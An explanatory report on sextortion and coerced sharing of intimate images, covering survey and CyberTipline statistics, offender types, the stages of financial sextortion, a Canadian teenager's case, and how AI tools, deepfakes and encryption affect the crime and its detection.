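# AI-generated sextortion and coerced sharing of intimate images: how the threat works and what safeguards address it

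## What is sextortion, and where does AI come into it?

Sextortion, short for sexual extortion, is blackmail with intimate images. The offender has, or claims to have, a nude or sexual picture of someone and threatens to show it to others unless that person pays, sends more pictures or meets some other demand. Victims include children and adults of both sexes. The offender may be a stranger in another country, a classmate or a husband.

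*Sextortion* (Ray and Henry, 2024) reviewed 24 studies and found agreement on three components: a threat, an intimate image that the offender threatens to share, and a demand. However, two of the studies also counted threats to reveal other embarrassing material, such as evidence of visits to pornographic sites. One study counted only demands for sex and another only demands for money, so figures from different studies do not always measure the same thing.

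The image used in sextortion can be fake. Thorn's *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025), a survey by a US child-protection nonprofit, asked about pictures "real or fake" because a convincing fake can frighten a victim as much as a photograph. The offender also doesn't have to publish anything. *Constructing Offender Typologies From Judicial Data* (Wang and Pei, 2026) distinguishes sextortion from other image-based abuse on this basis, because the threat itself coerces the victim and in many cases the image is never released. It is unclear how often offenders carry out their threats. In Thorn's survey, 17% of victims knew that the offender had done so, while one survey of young adults in Ray and Henry's review put the share at about half.

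"Sextortion" is the common word in research and in the news, but several child-protection bodies dislike it. ECPAT's *Terminology Guidelines* (2025), from an international network against the sexual exploitation of children, recommend "sexual extortion of children" and warn that "sextortion" risks trivialising the crime. *Why language matters* (2025), from the British children's charity NSPCC, prefers "sexually coerced extortion". It adds that children who contact the charity's Childline counsellors don't say "sextortion" either. They talk about being blackmailed, getting scammed, or someone making fake nudes of them, so a teacher may not hear the official term from a child.

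### What offenders demand

In autumn 2024, Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, of whom 285 said they had been the target of this kind of threat before they turned 18. When asked about the first time it happened, they could name more than one demand.

| Demand (% of victims, Thorn) | All | Men and boys | Women and girls | Knew offender in person | Knew offender only online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
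| More sexual images of the victim | 39 | 29 | 43 | 41 | 38 |
| Meeting in person | 31 | 24 | 39 | 33 | 30 |
| Staying in or returning to a relationship | 25 | 23 | 21 | 36 | 19 |
| Money | 22 | 36 | 13 | 17 | 25 |
| Looking or acting a certain way in images | 22 | 15 | 24 | 27 | 19 |
| Meeting online for sexual activity | 19 | 18 | 21 | 16 | 19 |
| Sexual images of someone else | 17 | 19 | 18 | 26 | 11 |
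| Hurting oneself | 9 | 8 | 6 | 11 | 8 |

The percentages add up to far more than 100 because the same offender may want pictures and a meeting, or pictures and money. Some of the groups are small (only 99 victims knew the offender in person), so a gap of a few percentage points means little, but the gap between boys and girls in demands for money is much wider.

Sextortion for money is usually called financial sextortion. These offenders use the picture as leverage and, as ECPAT points out, do not necessarily have any sexual interest in the victim. Offenders who demand more images may want them for themselves, or to trade or sell. Offenders who use an image to keep someone in a relationship are most often people the victim knows.

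Demands for self-harm are the rarest in the table and the most alarming. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) has a separate heading in its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, "sadistic online exploitation", for violent online groups and individuals who push children to hurt themselves and others. *Sexually Coerced Extortion*, from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British body that finds child sexual abuse images online and has them removed, describes the same threat from so-called Com groups, which extort children into producing humiliating sexual content and self-harm material. In Thorn's survey, 18% of LGBTQ+ respondents reported self-harm demands, compared with 6% of others, though from a base of only 78 people.

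### Who makes the threat

Partners and acquaintances commit much of the sextortion that researchers have recorded. Ray and Henry describe abusive partners who threaten to release images to stop a victim from leaving, seeking custody of children or applying for a protection order. The pictures often date from a time when both people were happy to share them. In Thorn's survey, 36% of victims knew the offender in person. About half of these victims named a current or former partner, nearly as many named a friend or someone from school, and one in ten named an adult family friend.

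Another 61% knew the offender only online, though 14% of this group still described the offender as a current or former partner. The offenders in these online-only cases also include the kinds that most public warnings describe: the lone adult who grooms a child for images, the hacker who steals pictures from an account, and the swindler with a false profile.

Organised groups are a third kind of offender, and they predate the current wave of financial cases. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, describes networks of the late 2010s that used Telegram and other encrypted messaging services. Members sought out vulnerable minors and women on social media, obtained images and personal information, and used these to force victims to produce more. Many participants could coordinate in the same chatrooms, and newcomers to many of the rooms had to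 provide victim images, do an interview or prove their identity before they could join. Criminal gangs that extort money are also organised, though a victim may be unable to tell a gang from a man acting alone.

Wang and Pei tried to sort offenders statistically, using 111 US federal cases and 17 variables such as fake identities, hacking and the type of demand. Four clusters came out:

- 87 offenders who mostly targeted minors for sexual material;
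- 10 who mostly targeted adults for money;
- 10 who combined hacking and identity fraud with sexual demands, in half the cases also demanded money, and sometimes sought to meet the victim;
- 4 technically skilled offenders who extorted minors for money, three of whose cases ended in a victim's death.

The last cluster is too small to generalise from, and the proportions also reflect which offenders US prosecutors charge and publicise. There is no cluster of abusive partners, although most of the surveys in Ray and Henry's review found that partners and other people the victim knew were more common offenders than strangers. Wang and Pei discuss an earlier scheme, built by reading cases for themes, that did include a type for violence between intimates and another for financial offenders working across borders.

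### Two moments of coerced disclosure

Coerced disclosure means sending an intimate image because of deception, pressure or threat. It can happen at two stages. Before any blackmail starts, an offender may obtain a first image by posing as someone else or by wearing down a reluctant target. Once he has that image, he can threaten to expose it unless the target sends more.

Researchers distinguish pressure to send an image from threats to share one. Ray and Henry call the first "sexting coercion" and left studies of it out of their review because they define sextortion as starting with a threat to share an image. *Five Forms of Coerced “Self-Produced” Child Sexual Exploitation Material* (Bloxsom, McKibbin and colleagues, 2024) also lists solicitation and sextortion separately. ECPAT describes how manipulation that may have lasted months gives way to rapid threats once the first sexual image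 arrives.

This distinction matters for intervention because a conversation leading up to the first image can look like ordinary flirting, with no threat for a parent or a computer program to notice. Of the 124 people in Thorn's survey who had knowingly sent the picture later used against them, 53% said the offender had pressured them or made them feel bad, and 31% said the offender had tricked them. Yet 48% had trusted the person to keep the picture private, and 43% had considered the relationship a wanted romantic or sexual one. Many gave both kinds of reasons. After the threat, the coercion is explicit, and 18% of all victims in the survey responded by sending more sexual images of themselves. However, force or threats can also come before the first picture, as 23% of those who had knowingly sent one said had happened to them.

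Just over half of the victims Thorn surveyed said they had never knowingly shared the image with the person who threatened them. Asked how offenders had got the pictures, 44% of victims mentioned a recording or screenshot made without consent, 23% someone else's photo passed off as theirs, 13% an AI-made fake and 12% hacking.

A sexual image from either moment is child sexual abuse material (CSAM) if the person in it is under 18. Child-protection organisations use this term in place of "child pornography", and it includes sexual images that minors make of themselves under pressure. Some of the literature calls these images "self-produced", a phrase that Bloxsom and colleagues keep in quotation marks because it can suggest that the child is responsible.

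### From known offenders to financial sextortion

Much of the recent history comes from reports to the CyberTipline, the US system for reporting suspected online sexual exploitation of children, which NCMEC has run since 1998. Anyone can file a report, but US companies must do so when they become aware of suspected CSAM, online enticement (which includes sextortion) or child sex trafficking on their services. The duty to report enticement began only with the REPORT Act of 2024, so enticement totals from before and after the law are hard to compare.

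Girls made up 78% of the minors in sextortion reports from October 2013 to April 2016, and boys 15%, according to NCMEC. Few victims in surveys from the period reported demands for money, only 9% in Janis Wolak and David Finkelhor's 2016 survey and 7% in one that Thorn ran a year later. Next Gen Men's *Trends in Financial Sextortion*, a repost of the introduction to a report by Thorn and NCMEC, describes the demands in this older pattern as sexual or relational, with roughly half the threats coming from people the victim knew offline.

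By early 2022, the reports had changed. Hayley Elizondo, who oversees the NCMEC team that handles reports from the public, compared notes with colleagues and found that they had all been hearing from frightened teenage boys whose blackmailers wanted money, according to NCMEC's *Behind the Scenes* (2024). The CyberTipline received 10,731 reports of financial sextortion in 2022 and 26,718 in 2023. The FBI received over 13,000 similar reports between October 2021 and March 2023, according to WTOP's *FBI reports big rise in ‘sextortion’* (2024). The offenders were overseas and often posed as teenage girls. The surge has continued despite several rounds of platform changes, according to AP's *As teen sextortion surges* (2026).

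NCMEC's description of sextortion before then, in which offenders targeted girls to get more pictures, is too simple. NCMEC's own older figures include boys, and the same page lists money or goods as one of offenders' three main objectives at the time. Sextortion of girls and demands for images also continue. In Thorn's 2024 survey, teenage girls were about as likely as teenage boys to report sextortion (21% and 19%), and more victims faced demands for images than for money.

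Boys account for 95% of the cases in IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*, but those are all reports to one British service, Report Remove, that children use to ask for their own images to be taken down. Financial sextortion seems to have emerged alongside the relationship-based kind, with different offenders. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) cites an analysis of Reddit posts by people seeking help, which found that current and former partners were behind the non-financial cases, while strangers were more often behind the financial ones.

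### Where AI can enter

An offender could use AI at three points.

- **Writing the conversation:** a language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, can compose the messages that win a target's trust or press a demand.
- **Making the persona believable:** AI tools can give the false identity that an offender presents to a target a face, a voice or fluent command of the target's language.
- **Fabricating the image:** an image generator can turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a synthetic intimate image, also called a deepfake nude.

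Fabrication changes the order of events described above. *Traces of Abuse* (2026), which examines how generative AI affects investigations, divides older sextortion into two phases, starting with an exchange in which the offender obtains the picture. An offender with an image generator needs only a reference photo and can skip that exchange, which would have left traces for the police. The first real sexual image may then come after the threat. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes offenders who use a fake to coerce a minor into making real sexual images, and others who only threaten to create a fake.

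The options for preventing this misuse depend partly on where the software runs. A language model learns from very large amounts of text which words tend to follow others, and uses this to write and answer messages. Most people use one through its developer's service, where the developer can build in refusals, look for abuse and close accounts. Some developers also publish threat reports, which describe misuse they found and stopped. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, outside the developer's supervision. Some image generators run on their developers' services, and others are open-weight.

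Companies rely heavily on classifiers to find abuse among millions of messages or pictures. These programs sort text or images into categories, such as likely coercion or not. They can assess new material, but they are sometimes wrong. Hash matching, which recognises copies of an image by a short numerical fingerprint, is narrower. It works well for pictures already on a list, but it can't detect one that an offender has just obtained or generated.

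End-to-end encryption limits both methods because only the sender and the recipient can read a message. This protects private conversations from criminals and the platform, but it also prevents the platform from scanning content on its servers. Any check has to run on the user's device, use information other than the content, or wait until someone in the conversation reports it.

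## How do offenders get people to send images and keep complying?

Strangers who blackmail for money tend to follow the same steps. The offender makes contact under a false persona, turns the conversation sexual, moves it to a more private channel and sends a nude picture to get one in return. Then he threatens to expose the target, and if the target pays, he asks for more. Partners, acquaintances and groups that want control over a child usually take longer and have other ways to keep a victim compliant.

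### The Canadian teenager and his blackmailer

Police never solve most sextortion cases, so accounts from both sides are rare. The Associated Press (AP) and the US documentary series FRONTLINE obtained one by tracing the man who blackmailed a Canadian teenager. FRONTLINE's *A Canadian Teen Was Blackmailed After Sending Nude Images* (2026) identifies him only as Ayomide, a student in his early twenties whom reporters met in Lagos, Nigeria. He showed them his chat histories, and they spoke to the victim after the teenager turned 18.

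*Yahoo boy poses as woman to blackmail, extort Canadian teenager* (Ogunsemore, 2026), a Nigerian newspaper's summary of the investigation, describes how Ayomide used the name "Ava" to get a nude picture from a 15-year-old boy. He followed the boy on TikTok, chatted with him and persuaded him to move to an encrypted messaging app. Ayomide then sent a nude picture he had found on the internet, pretending it showed Ava, and talked the boy into sending one of himself. As soon as he had it, he threatened to send it to the boy's family, friends and employer.

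"My mind couldn't think anymore," the teenager told the AP. He paid US$500 and asked whether they could go their separate ways, but Ayomide replied that it wasn't over.

Reporters examined more than 200 WhatsApp messages that Ayomide had sent the boy, many of them threats to reveal his identity and post the photograph. In one, Ayomide tried to pressure the boy by saying how disappointed his mother would be. He also sent the boy's own personal details and a screenshot of the boy's TikTok followers, to show that he knew whom to contact. The boy says he lost close to $2,000, while Ayomide says he received only a few hundred.

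The demands ended without a final payment. Ayomide sent more than 100 messages over 11 days, and at some point the teenager stopped answering. Ayomide says he never released the photograph, but his word is the only evidence. When the AP reached the victim about three years after the first contact, he still hadn't told his family.

Ayomide told reporters that he needed the money for rent and school fees, that he felt bad, and that he would apologise if he could. In NigerianEye's *How Nigerian student reportedly blackmailed Canadian teen with unclad photos* (2026), the teenager said he couldn't take an apology from a "master manipulator" seriously. Ayomide also promised to stop, but the investigation found that about a year later he was working with a group of other scammers at his university.

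### Contact and quick intimacy

Ayomide followed hundreds of foreign men and boys on TikTok and started conversations with those who followed him back. He estimated that about 10 in every 50 followed him back, and that five of those 10 were willing to chat. The target is flattered by an attractive stranger's interest and can't see how many other people the account has approached. Moderators can see this, and they should look more closely at a profile that follows hundreds of unconnected young men in other countries.

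Offenders also try to seem local. *Swipe right for sextortion*, a warning from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, describes overseas blackmailers whose calls and messages appear to come from an Australian number. It adds that generative AI now helps offenders avoid the spelling and grammar mistakes that used to give them away. A familiar dialling code or fluent English is therefore weak evidence that a new contact is genuine.

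Many victims never find out who they were dealing with. Of the 177 people in Thorn's survey who knew the offender only online, 45% believed the offender had lied about their identity, and another 20% weren't sure. Boys in the survey reported a female offender almost as often as a male one (38% and 43%), which may partly reflect the personas offenders used. Among girls, 76% said the offender was male.

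In financial cases, offenders establish intimacy very quickly. Lauren Coffren of NCMEC, quoted in FEDagent's *Report Details Changing Nature of Financial Sextortion; Teenage Boys Majority Victims*, said that grooming in other cases could take days, weeks or months, but that it now happens "within minutes and hours". A stranger turning the conversation sexual on the first day is one of the earliest signs a target can notice, though it isn't proof, because teenagers also flirt quickly with people who mean no harm.

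### The private channel and the exchange of pictures

The offender then suggests talking on another platform. In reports to eSafety, first contact was often on Tinder, Instagram or Grindr, and the conversation then moved to WhatsApp, Telegram or another messaging service. *Traces of Abuse* cites a study in which most sextortion victims had contact with the offender on at least two platforms.

Moving to an encrypted chat isolates the target from friends who might notice a new contact and moderators who might spot the account. Coffren told the AP that offenders try to take children to places "where that communication may not be detected", according to Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Takeaways from the AP and FRONTLINE investigation into sextortion* (2026). Each company then sees only part of what happened. The first platform may have a record of harmless small talk and an invitation to leave, while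 the second may have a threat with no history before it.

A request to change apps means little by itself, because people who like each other also swap numbers. It is more worrying when it comes soon after a stranger's first message and the conversation is already sexual.

Some offenders choose services where messages disappear. According to eSafety, people commonly but wrongly believe that nobody can capture evidence there. The same belief gives people who send pictures a false sense of safety. In Thorn's survey, 32% of victims said the offender had taken a screenshot of a disappearing message, and 20% said the offender had recorded their live webcam video without consent.

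The offender usually sends a nude picture first, and the target may feel that he owes one in return or that refusing would be unkind. The picture shows somebody else, so the offender risks nothing, but the exchange appears fair because each person seems to hold something that could embarrass the other. Ayomide's picture came from the internet, and eSafety reports that some offenders send images of previous victims. The warning sign at this stage is an unrequested nude from someone the target has never met, followed by a request for one of him.

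Meanwhile, the offender may be collecting the names of the target's relatives and friends. eSafety describes blackmailers who search for them through the target's Instagram, Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat accounts. A new contact's interest in the target's family, school or followers can seem like ordinary curiosity until the contact makes a threat.

### The threat

Once the offender has the picture, his tone changes abruptly. According to Thorn's summary of its research on financial sextortion, threats often start within hours of first contact. The timing varies more across sextortion as a whole. Among the 56 victims in Thorn's later survey who had knowingly sent an image to someone they knew only online, 29% received demands within a day and about three-quarters within a month.

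Offenders create urgency so that victims act before they can think or ask for help. eSafety describes countdowns and threats meant to force a quick decision. The deadline is artificial, since the offender can extend it at any time and loses his hold over the victim if he publishes the picture, but a frightened teenager is unlikely to realize this while messages keep arriving.

The threat works through shame, so blackmailers name the people whose opinion matters most to the victim, as Ayomide did with the boy's mother and employer. Among all the victims Thorn surveyed, 72% had faced a threat to spread the image or personal information, and 30% had faced a threat to get them into trouble with family, friends, school or the police. A minor who has sent a nude may believe that he has committed a crime himself, which makes it harder to tell an adult.

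Shame also isolates victims. According to a training sheet from NCJTC, a US training centre for criminal justice workers, offenders intend this isolation and count on victims' reluctance to tell a parent. Only 23% of the victims in Thorn's survey had told their parents, and 16% had neither told anyone nor reported it.

A parent is therefore more likely to notice the effects than the threat itself. These may include sudden panic over a phone, an urgent need for money or the purchase of several gift cards. Of the 60 victims in Thorn's survey who received demands for money, 79% said the offender wanted it through a payment app, 23% by gift card and 20% in cryptocurrency. Some offenders also move the money through other people's accounts. eSafety reports that these can be previous victims' bank accounts, so a request to pass on a stranger's payment is another warning sign.

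### Why paying seldom ends it

A victim who pays can't be sure the offender has deleted the picture, because they can't check for copies. The payment also shows the offender that the victim is frightened and can find money. Ray and Henry describe research in which victims who sent money or further images often faced escalating threats, with demands for more of the same or, in some cases, for sex.

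eSafety likewise says that paying rarely makes the threats stop. Regulators and helplines hear mostly from people whose problem has continued, so their records can't show exactly how often an offender takes one payment and leaves. But the incentives point the same way as the reports. It costs an offender almost nothing to ask again, and he already has a victim who has paid once.

Victims keep complying because they hope the next payment will be the last. The Canadian teenager thought $500 would end the matter, and once he had paid it, he had more reason to believe that a little more would be enough. Another demand after a supposedly final one is the clearest sign that the offender doesn't intend to stop.

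The second demand may also be for something different, such as access to an account. In October 2025, the BBC reported that a blackmailer had demanded an American boy's Facebook login. A password gives an offender access to the victim's contacts and private messages, so a request for one is a warning sign for anyone helping the victim.

Most victims who face a demand for money don't seem to pay. In Thorn's survey, 7% of all victims said they had paid, about a third of the share who had faced such a demand.

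### Slower coercion by people the victim knows

Ray and Henry describe a study of 258 romance fraud reports to Australia's Scamwatch service, which found different patterns for men and women. Men typically moved quickly to a platform suited to intimate conversation, exchanged images and faced immediate blackmail, mostly for money. For women, the blackmail usually happened in an established relationship in which they had earlier shared images by consent.

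In Thorn's survey, victims who knew the offender in person had a different experience from those who knew the offender only online.

| % of victims (Thorn) | Knew offender in person | Knew offender only online |
|---|---|---|
| Demands began within a day of sharing the image | 7 | 29 |
| Threat to spread the image or personal information | 83 | 66 |
| Threat of stalking or physical harm | 47 | 30 |
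| Threat to get the victim into trouble | 41 | 23 |
| Offender carried out a threat, as far as the victim knew | 33 | 8 |
| Victim stayed in or returned to a relationship | 25 | 8 |
| Victim met the offender in person | 27 | 8 |
| Victim sent sexual images of someone else | 18 | 6 |
| Victim sent more sexual images of themselves | 20 | 18 |
| Victim paid money | 9 | 6 |

The first row covers only victims who had knowingly shared the image (65 who knew the offender in person and 56 who didn't). The corresponding numbers for the other rows are 99 and 177.

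A former boyfriend or a classmate knows the victim's friends and family and may see the victim every day. He can make believable threats of violence, and he has more reasons to carry out a threat, such as revenge or status at school. A stranger abroad gains little by publishing a picture, although some do, and the victim might not find out. Victims sent further images of themselves about equally often whether the offender was someone they knew or a stranger.

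Of the victims who knew the offender in person, 54% said it was another minor. Offenders whom victims believed to be minors more often demanded that the victim stay in or return to a relationship (33%, compared with 21% for adults), while those believed to be adults more often wanted additional images (49%, compared with 34% for minors).

Real affection and fear of losing the relationship also add to the pressure. There may be no suspicious profile or move to another app, so an outsider has to look at how the two people behave. Images may be involved if a partner mentions old pictures during arguments, or if a girl returns to a boyfriend she had seemed afraid of.

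Girls, who more often face demands for further images, were also about twice as likely as boys to send them (23% and 11%).

Offenders' demands also varied with the victim's age. Victims who were 12 or younger at the time were more likely than those aged 16 or 17 to face demands to pose or act in a certain way (36% compared with 15%) or to take part in sexual activity by webcam (33% compared with 15%). Demands for money were most common among 16- and 17-year-olds, at 29%. The youngest group included only 49 victims, so its percentages are approximate.

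### Grooming and groups that seek control

Adults who groom children for images often manipulate their emotions for some time before making any threat. *Can We Automate the Analysis of Online Child Sexual Exploitation Discourse?* (2022) classifies offenders' behaviour in these chats. Offenders test boundaries by introducing sexual topics and watching whether the child continues. They offer reassurance and sympathy, make the child feel guilty, present themselves as the victim, and criticise other people in the child's life. They also bargain, offering money or affection.

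Guilt and isolation matter more here than urgency. The child may come to feel responsible for the offender's happiness and to see parents or friends as the problem. Warning signs include a child starting to repeat an online friend's complaints about the family, receiving unexplained gifts, or becoming distressed when unable to answer messages. A moderator reading one message at a time would miss much of this manipulation, since reassurance and sympathy are harmless in most conversations.

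Some offenders work in groups to coerce children. Bloxsom and colleagues review research on networks that meet on social media, divide the work among members and keep shared records of who does what. These networks have hierarchies, and in some of them a member can formally ask others to target a particular child. Members also exchange guides to exploiting children and avoiding the police.

Groups that seek domination, including the Com groups that IWF describes, want obedience, and paying wouldn't satisfy them. They push a victim towards more degrading acts or self-harm, and each new recording gives them something worse to threaten with, so the victim has more to lose by refusing than at the start. Unexplained injuries together with secrecy about an online group are reasons for an adult to step in at once.

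Online romance scams can also turn into sextortion. *Love as Bait*, a review of research on these scams, calls one of the final stages "the squeeze", when the scammer turns to blackmail because the victim refuses to pay more or has no money left. The scammer may use sexual images the victim sent earlier or pressure the victim into making some. An adult victim's relatives may know about the lost money long before they learn of the images.

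### Yahoo Boys and scam compounds

Many of the financial offenders investigators have traced are in Nigeria, where people call online fraudsters Yahoo Boys. According to the BBC, the name comes from the email service scammers used in the early 2000s. *Yahoo Boys* (2024), a report from the US-based Network Contagion Research Institute, linked virtually all financial sextortion of minors at the time to these fraudsters. The report described them as a "distributed" group.

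Offenders seem to be loosely connected rather than part of a single gang with one leader. Ayomide learned the method from friends while studying computer science and training as a barber. The BBC's *Dead in 6 hours* describes a web of Nigerian social media accounts that shared advice on sextortion, much of it in Nigerian Pidgin. The Nightly, an Australian news outlet, carried a warning that established scammers recruit lower-level ones from their followers.

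Other offenders work in more organised settings. In so-called Hustle Kingdoms, young men live and work together under an experienced scammer, who takes a share of their earnings. Sahara Reporters (2025) says these groups run romance scams as well as sextortion. FRONTLINE reports that universities have also become training grounds, and Ayomide's later group is an example.

The sums offenders collect vary widely. In November 2023, US prosecutors charged a Nigerian man and four others over an operation that allegedly received more than $2.5 million in Bitcoin from victims. Ayomide says he made a few hundred dollars from the Canadian boy.

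More than 90% of Nigerian workers have no stable, formal job, and many see scamming as a way to get through university or start a legitimate career. Adedeji Oyenuga, a criminologist at Lagos State University, told the AP there is pride in being a Yahoo Boy. The head of Nigeria's Economic and Financial Crimes Commission calls them a "national shame".

The 2024 report's "virtually all" is too strong a description of the crime today. FEDagent's account of research from the same year also names networks in Côte d'Ivoire. More recently, the International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking nonprofit, traced reports of child sextortion to scam compounds in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. The AP cites Interpol as saying that organised criminal groups in West Africa and Southeast Asia are increasingly interested in sextortion.

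Scam compounds are guarded sites where criminal companies run large-scale online fraud. Some of the workers are trafficking victims whom recruiters lured with false job offers and whom the operators hold by force. The person typing a threat to a teenager may therefore be doing so under threat of violence, and arresting that person would leave the operators free to replace them.

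## How common is sextortion, and what does it do to victims?

Sextortion is common, but its exact prevalence is unknown. NCMEC receives more reports every year, and in recent surveys the share of American teenagers who have experienced it ranges from 6% to 20%. Research on the harm is also uneven. Many victims clearly suffer badly, but it is less clear how much of their later distress the threats caused.

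### Reports to NCMEC

NCMEC began tracking financial sextortion as a separate trend in 2022. It counted more than 50,000 reports for 2025, or 137 a day (NCMEC, 2026), and FRONTLINE cites more than 40,000 by August 2026.

| Year | Reports of financial sextortion | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,731 | – |
| 2023 | 26,718 | +149% |
| 2024 | more than 36,000 | about +35% |
| 2025 | more than 50,000 | about +37% |
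| 2026, by August | more than 40,000 | – |

If reports keep arriving at the same rate, the 2026 total will be between 60,000 and 70,000. Some of the early growth may have come from staff and companies learning to recognise these cases, but that is a less convincing explanation for the increases since 2024.

In 2025, NCMEC received more than 80,000 reports of sextortion of all kinds, including demands for images. If that number includes all the financial reports, about three in five concerned money. Yet only 22% of the victims in Thorn's 2024 survey had faced a demand for money. A likely reason for the gap is that a stranger who blackmails many people from one account leaves evidence that companies can find, while a boy who threatens his girlfriend with old pictures may never come to their attention.

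Companies file most sextortion reports, so the totals depend partly on how they detect and report abuse. Across all categories of child exploitation, companies submitted 21.2 million of the CyberTipline's 21.3 million reports in 2025. Just over 300 companies sent reports, and five of them sent more than three-quarters. A new detection tool or a policy change at one large company could therefore shift the national figures even if the number of victims stayed the same.

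Reports of online enticement, the category that includes sextortion, rose by 158% in 2025 to 1.4 million. NCMEC attributes part of the increase to the REPORT Act, which now requires companies to report online enticement. The Act can't explain the whole rise in financial sextortion, because reports of it had already more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, before Congress passed the Act.

Members of the public are also reporting more. Victims filed more than 5,700 CyberTipline reports of all kinds in 2025, over twice as many as in 2024. Among sextortion reports from the public where NCMEC knows how the person reporting is related to the victim, 94% come from the child or a parent. It is good news that more children are asking for help, but this can raise the number of reports even if the crime is no more common.

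One case can also produce several reports. If an offender meets a boy on one platform and threatens him on another, both companies may file a report, and so may the boy. Other cases produce none. NCMEC says offenders are moving conversations to private and encrypted apps more quickly, which makes related cases harder to connect. It also says some encrypted platforms report little or nothing. As more conversations become encrypted, the number of reports could fall even as the crime grows.

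### Surveys of teenagers

Thorn has published two very different recent estimates of how common sextortion is among American teenagers, one from its 2024 survey and the other in *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). A third comes from Justin Patchin of the University of Wisconsin-Eau Claire and Sameer Hinduja of Florida Atlantic University, who have studied sextortion among adolescents since 2016 and report their latest results in the Cyberbullying Research Center's *Sextortion and Teen Suicide*. For adults, the often-quoted "one in seven" comes from Henry and Umbach's *Sextortion: Prevalence and correlates in 10 countries* (2024).

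| Survey | Respondents | Experience counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn, autumn 2024 | 724 Americans aged 13–17, within a sample of 1,200 | A threat to share a sexual image of them, real or fake, to make them do something | 20% |
| Thorn, late 2025 | 657 Americans aged 13–17, within a sample of 1,003 | The same, in almost identical words | 6% |
| Cyberbullying Research Center, May 2025 | About 3,500 Americans aged 13–17 | A threat to spread explicit, intimate or embarrassing sexual images, usually to obtain something | 15.4% |
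| Henry and Umbach, mid-2023 | 16,693 adults in 10 countries | A threat to post, send or show a nude or sexual image of them, since they turned 18 | 14.5% |

The gap between Thorn's two results can't reflect a real fall in the crime. Both surveys asked teenagers whether they had ever experienced sextortion, and most of those aged 13 to 17 in 2024 were still in that age range a year later. Those who had been blackmailed by 2024 would still count as victims in 2025.

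The difference must therefore come mostly from how Thorn ran the surveys. Thorn suggests that question order may have mattered, along with respondents' ages and their guesses about what the person threatening them wanted. In 2024, the question came near the start of a survey devoted to deepfake nudes, online solicitation and sextortion. In the 2023 edition of Thorn's annual survey, it came at the end, when respondents may have been tired or had a narrower idea of what counted.

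Both samples also have gaps. Thorn recruited minors through their parents or caregivers, who had to consent, so teenagers from restrictive or unsupportive homes were probably less likely to take part. It drew the 2025 respondents from panels of people who had already signed up to take surveys, and weighting the sample to match the census doesn't make it random. The "one in five" figure is best treated as the upper end of a range.

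The problem's rate of growth is also uncertain. Thorn found much higher rates in 2024 than in 2023 and concluded that sextortion had become more common, though it thought the position of the question had also contributed. Its annual survey has since shown no increase. About 8% of teenagers reported sextortion in the 2023 edition, which used a slightly broader definition of a sexual image, compared with 6% in 2025.

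Patchin and Hinduja have surveyed middle and high school students about sextortion three times and found a steep rise. In 2016, 5% of roughly 5,000 students had experienced it, compared with 5.3% in 2019 and 15.4% by May 2025. The AP and FRONTLINE based their statement that sextortion has tripled in a decade to nearly 15% of students on these surveys. The increase came in the years when NCMEC's reports of financial sextortion surged. According to PsyPost, the 2025 survey used quotas to match the US population by characteristics such as age and gender. This common method can't show whether the teenagers who agreed to answer differed from those who didn't.

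Galoustian (2026) reports in *Study Finds Teen ‘Sexting’ Surge, Warns of Sextortion, Privacy Risks*, a Florida Atlantic University announcement, that about half of the teenagers in the 2025 survey who had sent someone a sexual image had experienced sextortion. Teenagers who had sent one made up 24% of the sample, up from 14% in 2019. About 12% of all teenagers surveyed had therefore both sent an image at some point and experienced sextortion, and they were roughly three-quarters of the survey's victims. Teenagers who had sent an image to somebody other than a current partner were nearly five times as likely to experience sextortion as those who had sent images only to a partner.

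Almost a third of the teenagers in the survey who had received a sexual image also admitted threatening someone to get what they wanted. This result is hard to take at face value because it amounts to about one in ten of all respondents, while the earlier studies of young people in Ray and Henry's review found that between 0.7% and 3% had made such threats. Teenagers may now blackmail one another far more often than before. Some respondents may also have counted half-joking threats between friends, or answered carelessly, in which case the share of victims could be inflated too.

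All the recent US results are higher than those in the studies Ray and Henry reviewed, where between 2.6% and 5% of young people had been victims. A real increase since those studies may explain part of the difference.

The surveys broadly agree that teenage boys and girls are about equally likely to be victims. Among the 18- to 20-year-olds in Thorn's 2024 survey, however, 36% of women and 24% of men said they had been victims before they turned 18. LGBTQ+ respondents had higher rates than others in both Thorn surveys (38% compared with 21% in 2024, and 13% compared with 3% in 2025, when only 80 took part). But Patchin and Hinduja found that, among teenagers who had sent an image, heterosexual teenagers were more likely to be victims.

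### Surveys of adults

In Henry and Umbach's survey, the largest of adults, the polling company YouGov questioned at least 1,600 people in each of 10 countries: the United States, Mexico, Australia, South Korea and six in Europe (Spain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and Poland). Overall, 15.7% of men and 13.2% of women said that someone had threatened to share an intimate image of them. LGBTQ+ respondents were about twice as likely as others to say so, and younger adults reported more threats than older ones. Victims most often said that a current or former partner was responsible. Of all respondents, 4.8% admitted making such a threat.

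Because the survey question didn't mention a demand, the results include threats made only out of spite, such as a man threatening to post a picture after a break-up. Most researchers wouldn't call that sextortion. "One in seven" is therefore a good estimate of how many adults have faced a threat to share an image, but it is probably too high for how many have been blackmailed.

The combined figure also reflects some countries more than others because the researchers weighted it by population, so the United States counts for far more than Denmark. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, which uses the same survey, reports a weighted total of 22.6% across all the kinds of abuse it covers, including secret filming and sharing without consent. A simple average of the 10 countries would be lower, at about 19.5%, because Mexico and the United States have high rates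 and most of the European countries have low ones, such as 13.6% in Poland.

Google funded the study through a grant and employs one of its two researchers, Rebecca Umbach, according to Zheng's announcement for RMIT University in Melbourne, *One in seven adults have experienced someone threaten to share their intimate*. The result is within the range of 4% to 18.7% that Ray and Henry found for adults in earlier surveys, although some of those surveys didn't exclude threats from childhood.

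### Why reports and percentages can't be combined

Dividing a CyberTipline count by a survey percentage, or the reverse, doesn't give a reporting rate or a yearly risk. The count is the number of reports received in one year about children anywhere in the world, while the percentage is the share of people in a particular country who say they have ever experienced sextortion.

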